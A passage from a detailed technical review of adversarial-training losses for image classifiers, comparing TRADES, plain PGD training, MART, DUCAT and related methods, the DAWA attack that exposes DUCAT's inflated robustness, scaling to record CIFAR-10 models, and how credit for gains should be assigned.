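| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Clean, with DUCAT | AutoAttack, with DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 88.81% | 58.61% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 77.74% | 48.17% |
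| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 80.65% | 50.18% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 89.51% | 57.18% |

The baseline columns also compare the older losses. TRADES is 0.9 points more robust than plain PGD training but 3.3 points less accurate on clean images, which is close to the earlier matched results. MART is no more robust than plain PGD training and is 5.0 points less accurate on clean images.

DUCAT appears to add 11.9 points to plain PGD training under AutoAttack, but only 0.6 to TRADES. On CIFAR-100 it adds only 0.2 points to plain PGD training under AutoAttack, although clean accuracy rises by 14.2. These uneven gains are suspicious, because a real 12-point improvement would be unlikely to vanish on a similar dataset. Wang and colleagues also compare DUCAT with 18 other methods, but took those methods' figures from the original papers or other published sources, so that comparison isn't matched.

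### The attack on dummy classes

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed that DUCAT's gain came from how its robustness was tested. A standard attack is designed to push the correct class's score below some other score. With DUCAT, the easiest score to raise is usually that of the correct class's dummy partner, which the system converts back into the correct answer.

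Suppose the correct class has a score of 2, its dummy partner has 4, and the strongest wrong class has 3. By the standard rule the attack has succeeded, because 2 is less than 4. But the system predicts the dummy class and returns the right answer. A real success requires the wrong class to beat both partners:

$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y'}) - \max_{k\notin\{y,\,y'\}} z_k < 0$$

In the example, the left side is 4 − 3 = 1, so the attack has failed. If the attack lowers the dummy's score to 2.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the left side becomes −0.5 and the system gives a wrong answer.

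This mismatch would also keep AutoAttack from running all of its attacks on some images. Once one attack pushed an image into its dummy class, AutoAttack would count that image as finished and skip the later attacks.

DAWA lowers the scores of both partners and adjusts the emphasis between them during the attack. It also divides all the scores by the gap between the two highest, which avoids the rounding problem that can leave PGD with a zero gradient. On CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255, DAWA reduced DUCAT's robust accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%. Elsewhere in the paper, Yu and colleagues report 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under a 1,000-step version of DAWA. They may have measured these on a different copy of the model, but accuracy falls by about half in both comparisons.

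This one result is enough to overturn the claim, because accuracy under any valid attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. DUCAT with plain PGD training is at most 29.52% robust, while Wang and colleagues' own plain PGD baseline scored 46.74% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack has no comparable flaw on the baseline, because the baseline has no dummy classes.

The usual threat model assumes an attacker who knows the whole system, including the conversion step that Wang and colleagues deliberately kept outside the network. They could reply that a real attacker might not know about that step, but anyone who could see the network would notice that it has 20 outputs for ten classes.

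### Decoupled KL

*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) makes a smaller change, replacing the KL penalty in TRADES. One can see what it alters by looking at how KL acts on the two predictions. If *z* are the class scores for the clean image and *v* those for the attacked one, the gradients of KL(*p*‖*q*) are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial v_j} = q_j - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j p_k\big[(z_j - z_k) - (v_j - v_k)\big]$$

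The KL loss trains a network exactly as two simpler losses would together, because its gradient is the sum of theirs. One is a cross-entropy that uses the clean prediction as its label. The other is a weighted squared error that compares the gaps between class scores on the clean image with those on the attacked image.

The earlier three-class example had probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on the attacked one. For the correct class, the gradient is −0.30 with respect to the attacked score and +0.25 with respect to the clean score. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the attacked score and lowers the clean one. Lowering the clean score makes the network less confident on clean images, which may help explain why TRADES loses clean accuracy.

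The squared-error part acts only on the clean scores, so it has no effect when the clean prediction is held fixed, as when a finished "teacher" network supplies it. The new loss lets this part act on the attacked scores too. With equal weight on both parts, the gradient on the attacked score in the example would go from −0.30 to −0.55. In practice, the loss also averages over each class, which changes these figures.

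The loss's claimed leading result on RobustBench is unlikely to come from a weak attack, because RobustBench uses AutoAttack. However, a high rank doesn't show how much the new loss contributed. Splitting the penalty also allows a separate weight on each part, so researchers have one more weight to tune than in TRADES.

A matched test would put the old and new penalties into the same TRADES code, tune both equally and change nothing else. No independent group seems to have published such a test. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, by Cui, Zhu and colleagues, builds on the same decomposition, but Jiequan Cui also led the original work, so the paper is not an independent check.

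### Additions that work with any loss

Researchers can add weight averaging to any of these methods without changing the loss. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), one of the remedies for robust overfitting, is another such addition. It dates from 2020 and changes the training objective to

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta+u)$$

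Here *u* is a change to the weights, and the set U limits it in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights.

1. Generate the attacked images as usual.
2. Move the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch.
3. Compute the gradient at these worse weights.
4. Restore the original weights and update them with that gradient.

AWP is meant to avoid the sharp loss landscapes suspected of causing robust overfitting. Step 2 needs one extra forward and backward pass. Plain PGD training with ten attack steps already needs eleven such passes, so AWP adds roughly 9% more computation.

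*L* can be any loss, so a fair comparison adds AWP to both TRADES and plain PGD training. It may still help one more than the other, since the harmful weight change in step 2 depends on the loss. To measure this, researchers need to train each loss with and without the addition, four runs in all, and calculate

$$\big[R(\text{TRADES}+A)-R(\text{TRADES})\big]-\big[R(\text{plain}+A)-R(\text{plain})\big]$$

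where *R* is robust accuracy and *A* is the addition. A positive result means that the addition helps TRADES more. For higher weight decay in Pang and colleagues' experiments, the result is slightly negative, so plain PGD training gained more. For DUCAT under AutoAttack the result is −11.3 points, but that figure mostly reflects the flawed test.

Pan and Yao's benchmark includes neither TRADES nor AWP, so it lacks the results needed to do the calculation for weight averaging or AWP. In the benchmark, weight averaging is associated with large gains for plain PGD training, of 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, but the results don't show whether TRADES would gain as much.

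## Does the choice of loss matter with larger models, more data and other datasets?

On CIFAR-10, extra training images add several times as much robustness as switching from plain PGD training to TRADES. TRADES keeps a small lead when both losses use the same extra images. In a 2023 comparison with 20 million generated images, the lead was 0.6 points under AutoAttack. On other datasets the lead vanishes or reverses, possibly because TRADES needs a different β for each dataset. The best-known record models on CIFAR-10 all use TRADES, but this is weak evidence that it is the better loss, because the most recent groups adopted it with the rest of an earlier recipe.

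### How much data and network size add

Gowal and colleagues measured the effects of data and network size with plain PGD training, so those effects don't come from the choice of loss. Adding 500,000 images to CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%. The runs with extra images also used larger batches and more epochs, but neither explains the gain, because on CIFAR-10 alone, batches of 1,024 gave 50.60% and training for 400 epochs gave 50.16%.

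The next table gives the gain in robust accuracy, in percentage points, from single changes to the same WRN-28-10 baseline.

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 46 layers instead of 28 | +1.22 | +0.99 |
| Twice the width | +0.98 | +1.49 |
| 46 layers and twice the width | +2.44 | +2.73 |
| Weight averaging (best setting) | +1.51 | +0.73 |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | +0.60 | +1.13 |
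| Extra images fill 70% of each batch, not 50% | | +0.95 |
| TRADES instead of plain PGD training | +1.11 | +1.04 |

Switching to TRADES helps about as much as doubling the network's width or adding 18 layers, and it requires much less extra computation. The double-width network took about five hours to train, compared with an hour and a half for the baseline, while TRADES adds only about one pass through the network to the eleven that plain PGD training makes at each step.

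The rows for network size are noisy. On CIFAR-10 alone, a WRN-34-15 scored 0.7 points lower than the shallower WRN-28-15, so a difference that small between two networks may be due to chance.

The choice of extra images matters too. When Gowal and colleagues used a different classifier to select and label a new set of 500,000 images from the same source, robust accuracy rose by another 0.7 points. Doubling that set to a million images brought no further gain. They selected the images that look most like CIFAR-10 first, so a larger set contains less relevant ones.

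### The record on CIFAR-10

Between 2019 and 2024, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose by 14 points. Carmon and colleagues' 2019 model, which combined TRADES with 500,000 real images, scored 59.53%. Gowal and colleagues reached 65.88% in 2020 with TRADES, a larger network, weight averaging, SiLU and a larger share of extra images in each batch.

The next large gains came from artificial images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.69% with 50 million images from a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. This group is not one of those behind MART, MAIL or DUCAT. Another group then raised the record to 71.07% by modifying the network's architecture.

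In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and amount of training data. They used these to choose the size of their network, which reached 73.71%. Newer entries on RobustBench may have passed that figure since.

| Year | Group | AutoAttack | Network | Extra images | Loss | Plain PGD training alongside? |
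|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 real | TRADES | Yes, in a later test by Gowal and colleagues |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 65.88% | WRN-70-16 | real | TRADES | Only on a WRN-28-10, without the other improvements |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70.69% | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | TRADES, β = 5 | Not in the main results |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | TRADES, β = 5 | Not in the main results |

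Wang and colleagues raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points without changing the loss function. A WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone reached 54.37% at its best checkpoint. Adding 50 million generated images raised its accuracy to 64.53%, and larger batches and four times as many epochs raised it to 67.17%. The larger WRN-70-16, trained for somewhat longer still, reached 70.69%.

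Image quality also mattered. The WRN-28-10 scored 57.78% with a million images that a generator made in five steps each, and 63.35% with a million made in 20 steps each.

The stopping rule and the value of β complicate comparisons on CIFAR-10 alone, but both matter much less with this much generated data. Without generated images, robust accuracy fell by 9.1 points between the best checkpoint and the last, but with 500,000 or more the two differed by less than 0.2 points. With a million generated images, AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 63.0% and 63.4% for every whole value of β from 3 to 8, and dropped to 62.3% at β = 2. Clean accuracy fell steadily from 92.5% at β = 2 to 90.3% at β = 8, so high values of β reduced clean accuracy without improving robustness.

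Bartoldson and colleagues also improved on the 2023 record without using more compute. They trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images, and scored 71.59%, a gain of 0.9 points. Slightly better generated images may account for some of the gain. They kept the same loss, and the gain was about as large as the TRADES lead in matched comparisons.

### Does its use in record models show that TRADES is better?

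Record-setting studies keep using TRADES, but this is weak evidence that it is the better loss because they did not choose it independently. Bartoldson and colleagues write that they follow Wang and colleagues' training approach. Wang and colleagues used almost the same training pipeline as a 2021 study by Rebuffi and colleagues, and mainly replaced the generated images.

Gowal and colleagues compared the losses before building their 2020 record model, and adopted TRADES after it beat plain PGD training by about a point on a WRN-28-10. That comparison is evidence for TRADES, but later record models add little to it, because groups that reuse a working recipe don't need to test each part.

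A loss that all the record models share also cannot explain why one scores higher than another. In the notation used earlier, the gain from an old TRADES record to a new one is

$$R(\text{TRADES}, s_{\text{new}}) - R(\text{TRADES}, s_{\text{old}})$$

and it contains no term for the loss. The whole 14.2-point rise from 2019 to 2024 therefore comes from data, network size and other settings. Plain PGD training might have risen by as much, by less or by more.

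The adoption of TRADES is still weak evidence that it is not much worse than plain PGD training. A single point can decide a record, so these groups had a reason to switch if they suspected plain PGD training would win, and some may have tried it without publishing the result. But plain PGD training also held a top place in 2020, with Rice and colleagues' model.

Gowal and colleagues also compared their final recipe, which includes TRADES, with plain PGD training on SVHN. Their recipe reached 56.83% robust accuracy with a WRN-28-10, while plain PGD training with early stopping, which they ran themselves on the same network, reached 50.08%. The 6.8-point gap combines the effects of the loss, weight averaging, the activation function and the batch size, so it doesn't show that TRADES is a better loss. When another group held the other settings fixed on SVHN, TRADES had no lead.

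### A comparison with 20 million generated images

That group's paper, *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023), also directly compares the two losses at a larger scale. The comparison used a WRN-28-10 and 20 million images from the same type of generator that Wang and colleagues used. All runs lasted 400 epochs, with a batch size of 512, a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ and the same learning-rate schedule.

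The paper's purpose was to promote a new reweighting method, VIR, so plain PGD training and TRADES were both baselines. VIR multiplies an image's loss by

$$w = \alpha\,e^{-\gamma p_y}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + c$$

Here *p* and *q* are again the clean and attacked predictions, and α, γ and *c* are constants. An image gets more weight if the model gives its correct class a low probability and if the attack changes the prediction a lot. The constant *c* keeps easy images from losing all influence. With the constants chosen for plain PGD training, an image with a clean probability of 0.1 on the correct class has about 70 times the weight of one with 0.9, if the divergence is 0.2 for both. When VIR is combined with TRADES, the weight applies only to the KL penalty.

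| Method | Clean | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 91.56% | 66.23% | 65.62% | 62.42% |
| TRADES | 90.33% | 65.74% | 64.01% | 63.03% |
| VIR with plain PGD training | 92.69% | 67.98% | 66.95% | 62.95% |
| VIR with TRADES | 89.73% | 67.23% | 65.47% | 64.31% |

TRADES is 0.61 points more accurate than plain PGD training under AutoAttack but 1.23 points less accurate on clean images. TRADES would therefore classify more images correctly overall only if an attacker altered more than about two thirds of them, almost the same threshold as in Gowal and colleagues' matched comparison without extra images. Plain PGD training is more accurate under the two weaker attacks.

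Variation between runs probably doesn't explain the 0.61-point gap, because results for each loss varied by only 0.11 to 0.13 points. The size of the test set is a bigger concern. With 10,000 images, a gap of 0.6 points is barely distinguishable from chance even if the two models disagree on no more than a tenth of them. The paper also doesn't say how the checkpoint was chosen, though Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this matters little with so many training images.

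The size of the gap is less certain than its sign. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary TRADES on the same network with the same number of generated images, epochs and batch size, and scored 64.27% under AutoAttack. That is 1.2 points above the TRADES result in the table, or twice the gap between the losses. They also used label smoothing and weight averaging, which the reweighting paper does not list for these runs, and either could help one loss more than the other.

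The same figure casts doubt on VIR's advantage over TRADES. VIR with TRADES scored 64.31%, practically the same as Wang and colleagues' ordinary TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower. VIR with plain PGD training looks better. It improved on plain PGD training in both clean and robust accuracy, but the gain under AutoAttack was only 0.5 points, and both gains come only from its inventors' own test.

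### Other datasets

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* also compares plain PGD training, TRADES and MART on four datasets without extra images. It trains every method for 115 epochs, with the same weight decay and learning rates on a given network, and averages the results over four seeds. The table gives each variant's difference from plain PGD training in percentage points. All rows except the second use a ResNet-18.

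| Dataset | Plain PGD, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack | TRADES, clean | MART, AutoAttack | MART, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.92% | +0.40 | −0.56 | −0.31 | −3.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (WRN-34-10) | 51.90% | +1.19 | −0.97 | −0.69 | −1.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.75% | +0.08 | +1.13 | +0.55 | −5.41 |
| SVHN | 45.94% | −0.30 | −0.80 | −2.55 | −1.10 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 18.06% | −1.25 | +0.32 | +1.17 | −2.88 |

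The CIFAR-10 rows agree closely with Pang and colleagues' matched runs on the same two networks. In their runs, the lead shrank again on the double-width WRN-34-20, so it does not grow steadily with network size. The WRN-34-20 has 186 million parameters, compared with 267 million for the 2023 record model.

On CIFAR-100, TRADES is no more robust than plain PGD training, but its clean accuracy is 1.1 points higher, so it offers a slightly better trade-off. On SVHN, TRADES is slightly worse on both measures, although the difference in robust accuracy could be due to chance.

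Tiny-ImageNet is the clearest case against TRADES. The 1.25-point deficit is about ten times its standard error over the four seeds. TRADES also trails by 1.1 points under PGD-20, so gradient masking is not the cause. A poor choice of β is more likely. The runs on ResNet-18 used β = 4, while Wang and colleagues used 5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 6 on SVHN and 8 on Tiny-ImageNet. Too small a β would produce the higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy seen in the table. A larger β might have closed the gap, but it would also have reduced clean accuracy somewhat.

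MART's results depend even more on the dataset. Its robust accuracy is 1.2 points higher than plain PGD training's on Tiny-ImageNet but 2.6 points lower on SVHN, and its clean accuracy is lower on every dataset. On SVHN, the weaker PGD-100 attack again reverses the ranking, putting MART 0.8 points ahead.

These runs also narrow down why plain PGD training did so badly in the MAIL paper. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it scored 3.0 points higher in these runs than in that paper, while TRADES scored almost the same in both. Both papers used the same weight decay and initial learning rate for that network, so neither setting explains the difference.

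### Larger images and L2 limits

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the 2025 study in which TRADES did better overall than plain adversarial training, resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many pixels as in a CIFAR-10 image. But it fixed TRADES's β at 1. The researchers argue that tuning β would give TRADES an unfair advantage because plain adversarial training has no such parameter.

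Plain adversarial training also has an adjustable setting with a similar effect, the perturbation limit used in training. Setting β to 1, a low value, favours clean accuracy over robustness. The 2025 study's overall score also rewards clean accuracy, so the low β may have raised TRADES's score while making its models less robust to attacks.

The record models under L2 limits were also not compared with a matched plain PGD run. At a limit of 128/255, Gowal and colleagues reached 74.50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone and 80.53% with extra images, and Wang and colleagues reached 84.86% with generated images. Both groups used TRADES and compared their models with earlier published ones, which differed in network, data and training. Their CIFAR-100 records, 36.88% in 2020 and 42.67% in 2023, also lack a matched PGD comparison. The matched results above cover only L-infinity limits, so it remains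 unclear whether TRADES beats plain PGD training under L2 limits.

### What a test at record scale would have to measure

Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws suggest a way to find out whether the loss would matter for the largest models. In its simplest form, their law is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in the network, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to many training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and *E* is what remains however large they become. In the full version, *B* and *E* also depend on the quality of the generated images.

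All their runs used TRADES with β = 5, and *L* is the TRADES loss, so the constants describe only TRADES. If each method's robust error followed a law of this form, a gap due only to the first two terms would disappear at a large enough scale, but some of the gap would remain if the two methods differed in *E*.

There is probably not much room for a difference in *E*. Bartoldson and colleagues' laws predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and people seem to do no better. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated the record model. Their average accuracy on the full test set was 90.5%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class, which the 8/255 limit was meant to prevent. Three people are a small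 sample, but if the count is roughly right, no loss should be expected to correct the errors on about 7% of the test set.

The existing comparisons are too few to show whether TRADES's lead shrinks with scale. It was 1.11 points on CIFAR-10 alone, 1.04 with 500,000 real images and 0.61 with 20 million generated ones. The apparent decline may only reflect that the last figure comes from a different group with different code, since two groups' results for TRADES alone differed by twice as much.

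A better test would need less compute than a record model, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES and a million generated images five times, and its AutoAttack accuracy varied by 0.12 points. Five runs of plain PGD training under the same settings would measure the gap between the two losses with a standard error of about 0.08 points from chance in training. Repeating the comparison with more images and larger networks would show whether the gap closes. The comparison would also need checking on ImageNet with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest this check for their own scaling results, which cover only wide residual networks.

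## What do the comparisons say about crediting progress to methods?

How much of an improvement to credit to a loss depends on what else changed and on the order in which the changes are counted. In one set of runs by Pang and colleagues, TRADES accounts for between 1.6 and 2.2 points of a 5.1-point rise in AutoAttack accuracy, and higher weight decay accounts for the rest. In the recipe that set a record in 2020, TRADES alone contributed 1.1 points of a gain of more than six. Researchers in other areas of machine learning have also retrained old baselines and found that new methods had received credit for better settings. Claims about robustness have the added risk that a better attack can later overturn them.

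### Why the order matters

In Pang and colleagues' runs on the WRN-34-10, plain PGD training at a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴ scored 48.72% under AutoAttack, and TRADES at 5×10⁻⁴ scored 53.83%. These models differ in both loss and weight decay. Starting from the plain PGD model, switching to TRADES first gives 50.94%, while raising the weight decay first gives 52.19%.

| Order of changes | Credit to the loss | Credit to weight decay | Total |
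|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, then weight decay | 2.22 | 2.89 | 5.11 |
| Weight decay, then loss | 1.64 | 3.47 | 5.11 |
| Average | 1.93 | 3.18 | 5.11 |

The new loss and the tuned weight decay each add more when applied first, because their gains overlap. Starting from the original model, the loss alone adds 2.22 points and the weight decay alone adds 3.47, but together they add 5.11, which is 0.58 less than the sum. A group that adds the loss to an old baseline and tunes the weight decay afterwards would therefore credit the loss with 2.22 points, whereas tuning the weight decay first would reduce that credit to 1.64.

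Averaging over the orders removes this ambiguity. With *R* for robust accuracy, the average credit to the loss is

$$\phi_{\text{loss}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(R_{\text{TRADES},\,2} - R_{\text{plain},\,2}\big) + \big(R_{\text{TRADES},\,5} - R_{\text{plain},\,5}\big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(2.22 + 1.64) = 1.93$$

where 2 and 5 stand for the weight decay in units of 10⁻⁴. Game theorists call this kind of average the Shapley value. The credits always add up to the total, and nobody can raise the credit of a favourite change by counting it first.

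But the 1.93-point average only reflects a bookkeeping rule that splits the overlap equally, and it isn't the gain anyone gets from switching to TRADES. Switching gains 2.22 points with a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴ and 1.64 points with 5×10⁻⁴, the value most recent papers use. The 1.64-point gain is therefore the relevant one for choosing a loss today.

The average also depends on the network. On the WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide, the loss accounts for 1.56 points of the 5.19-point rise by the same calculation, or 30% instead of 38%.

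The credit a method gets also depends on what one counts as a single change. TRADES changes both the training loss and the objective of the training attack, and Gowal and colleagues trained all four combinations on CIFAR-10. Switching to the TRADES loss adds 1.96 points with the original attack and 3.38 with the KL attack that TRADES uses, an average of 2.67. Switching to the KL attack subtracts an average of 1.56 points. One can report these two averages separately or report their sum, the 1.11 points that TRADES adds as a whole.

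The calculation gets expensive quickly. With *k* changes there are 2^*k* combinations to train, so five changes need 32 models, before any repeated runs.

### Taking apart the 2020 recipe

Without using extra images, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.80% for their WRN-28-10 baseline to 57.14% for their final model, a WRN-70-16, a gain of 6.34 points under the same attacks. The final model scored 57.20% under slightly different attacks.

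The recipe's four listed ingredients are TRADES, weight averaging, the SiLU activation function and a larger network, the WRN-70-16. It also used batches of 512 images instead of 128. Most of these changes were tested one at a time on the baseline, but the WRN-70-16 was never tested by itself. The table therefore uses the WRN-34-20, which was trained both alone and with the full recipe.

| Change to the baseline | Robust accuracy | Gain |
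|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | 52.91% | 2.11 |
| Weight averaging | 52.21% | 1.41 |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 1.11 |
| Batch size of 512 | 51.68% | 0.88 |
| SiLU | 51.40% | 0.60 |
| *Sum of the separate gains* | | *6.11* |
| All five together | 56.82% | 6.02 |

Their paper's main text reports a SiLU gain of 0.8 points, but the appendix results give the 0.60 shown here. Changing the batch size, which is not on their list of ingredients, gave almost as large a gain as TRADES.

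The separate gains add up almost exactly to the combined gain, which is surprising given the overlap between TRADES and weight decay, and may be luck. If every model varies between runs as much as the baseline did, the difference between the sum and the combined gain has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so we could easily miss an overlap of a full point. Some pairs of changes may also overlap while others strengthen each other. Pang and colleagues found that the gains from the tricks they combined did not fully add up.

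The gains from different methods are likely to overlap, because two changes that both reduce robust overfitting can't both remove the same overfitting. Gowal and colleagues suspect that weight averaging has a similar effect to adversarial weight perturbation, so a model with one might gain little from the other.

The comparisons do not include a run of the final recipe with plain PGD training in place of TRADES, which would show how much TRADES adds once everything else is in place. The 1.11-point gain comes from adding TRADES first, and the gain from adding it last could be larger or smaller.

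### What weight averaging adds

The gain credited to a single change, such as weight averaging, can vary with its settings. Gowal and colleagues tried nine values of the decay rate τ, the share of the old average that each update keeps. On CIFAR-10 alone, τ = 0.95 lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points, while 0.9975 raised it by 1.51 points and 0.999 by 1.41. They quote the 1.41-point gain in the text.

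That gain is slightly larger than the gain from TRADES and seems to come with a much smaller drop in clean accuracy. At τ = 0.999, clean accuracy was 0.2 points below the baseline, whereas TRADES lowered it by 2.1 points.

Part of the benefit of averaging comes from the stopping rule. Robust accuracy peaks briefly after the second learning-rate drop, so a researcher who saves checkpoints at intervals can miss the peak. With averaging, accuracy stayed near its maximum for about 25 epochs.

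The benefit of averaging depends on other settings. With extra images, the best gain was 0.73 points, and τ = 0.999 lowered accuracy by 1.25 points. At that value the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, and those runs used eight times as many images per update, so the average probably reached too far back into training. By contrast, Pan and Yao report two PGD results on CIFAR-10 that differ by 6.2 points, and averaging is the only difference in setup they name.

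Their learning-rate schedule may explain much of that larger gap. In Gowal and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 alone, a smoothly declining (cosine) schedule without averaging scored 3.3 points below a schedule with sudden drops. On their largest network, with extra images and averaging, the cosine schedule scored 0.24 points higher. If averaging repairs most of the harm done by a smooth schedule, it deserves much more credit in recipes that use such a schedule than in those that don't.

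### Identical settings or equal tuning?

A fair comparison can mean that every method uses the same settings, or that researchers put the same effort into tuning each method.

Pan and Yao argue for comparing methods under identical settings. If every method uses the same network, training schedule and dataset, none of those can explain a difference in score. The rule is also easy to follow and easy for readers to check. They ban extra images, partly because they suspect that very large sets of generated images resemble the test images closely enough to inflate scores.

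The difficulty is in choosing the settings, since the lead of TRADES changed with the weight decay that both losses shared.

In notes on Pang and colleagues' paper from November 2020, Li Haoyang objected to comparing methods under matched settings. On this view, the settings are probably part of the method, and comparisons should instead hold resources such as computation equal. Engineers tune every method on their own data anyway, so they care about the best result they can get with the resources they have.

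Pang and colleagues found that learning-rate warm-up, a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training, changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.4 points on a ResNet-18. But they tested it in ten-step PGD training, which uses far more computation than the fast single-step training its proponents had recommended it for. Li Haoyang considers that unfair, and the objection is reasonable because a technique may help only in the settings it was designed for.

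The objection is right about engineers, but if the settings belong to the method, a win belongs to the whole package, and nobody can tell whether the loss contributed. Settings that a group tuned for its own method also favour that method. If the baseline keeps its settings from 2017, the gap partly measures which method was tuned more recently.

Uneven tuning can even produce a gain when the new loss is no better. Suppose a group tries 20 configurations of its new loss, all exactly as good as the baseline, and reports the one with the best test score, but runs the baseline only once. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With the run-to-run variation of 0.23 points that Gowal and colleagues measured, the new loss would appear better by 0.43 points on average. Choosing the configuration on separate held-out images removes this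 false gain, as long as the group doesn't choose again on the test set.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) offers a more useful version of the idea that settings belong to the method. It argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A rule can be applied to a new dataset or to the baseline, unlike a number found by trial and error on CIFAR-10. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm 20 randomly chosen configurations for each test, picked the best by a stated rule, and repeated the entire study three times with new random choices. This required training 45,900 networks.

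Equal tuning can still favor one method over another. Twenty trials search one hyperparameter more thoroughly than they search four, so a method with more hyperparameters gets a less complete search. Whoever chooses the range of values to search may also know the good range for one method better than for another.

Equal tuning is still the better standard for deciding whether a loss helps, because each loss can then use settings that suit it. Identical settings are an acceptable substitute if the baseline does well under them. In Gowal and colleagues' runs with different training limits on CIFAR-10 alone, TRADES leads by about a point under both standards.

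### Audits in other fields

Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same class close together, so that a system can find similar images by distance. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested 13 metric learning losses in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. They tuned each loss with 50 rounds of automated search on held-out classes, then trained a network with it ten times using the best settings.

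On CUB200, a dataset of bird photographs, the nearest neighbour of a test image belonged to the right class 68.13% of the time with the contrastive loss, from 2006, and 67.50% of the time with ArcFace, from 2019. Papers in the field had often reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss.

Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline figures to a 2016 paper. Its implementation used only a small fraction of the available image pairs in each batch, and for a related loss it set a key parameter to 1, although the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers copied the figures instead of rerunning the baselines. The 47.04% baseline for plain PGD training probably has a similar history.

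Their summary, that progress since 2006 is roughly a flat line, is somewhat too harsh. On the other two datasets, the best newer losses beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 points for photographs of cars and 3.1 points for photographs of products for sale, well outside the confidence intervals. Their settings also put at least one method at a disadvantage. All the main results used batches of 32 images. The FastAP loss did poorly at that size but caught up with the others on CUB200 with batches of 256.

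Domain generalisation methods try to train a classifier on, say, photographs and paintings so that it also works on sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight specialised algorithms with ordinary training on seven datasets. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best specialised algorithm averaged 67.2%. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of their three rules for choosing settings.

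The rule for choosing settings mattered more than the algorithm. Average accuracy for ordinary training ranged from 63.8% to 68.9% depending on the rule, mainly because of one artificial dataset of coloured digits. There, the invariant risk minimisation algorithm beat ordinary training by 11.7 points when the researchers chose settings using images from the test domain, but fell 0.2 points behind when they used only the training domains. Early stopping played a similar role in the first comparison of TRADES with plain PGD training.

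Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also beat every previously published result with ordinary training, but they used a larger network and stronger data augmentation than most earlier papers, so they say their result doesn't refute the earlier work. Rice and colleagues' result has the same limit.

Audits of language models from 2025 reached similar conclusions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested models trained with reinforcement learning to solve math problems. Most gains were far smaller than the original papers had claimed. One popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

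Wen, Hall and colleagues compared ten optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. After careful tuning, the best still trained language models faster than AdamW, the standard choice, but the speed-up shrank from about 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

### An adversary in the test

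Unlike the metric-learning scores in these audits, which are counts on a fixed set of images, robust accuracy can fall long after publication because it depends on how well someone searched for adversarial examples. DUCAT, the method with dummy classes, lost about half its measured robustness when another group designed an attack for it.

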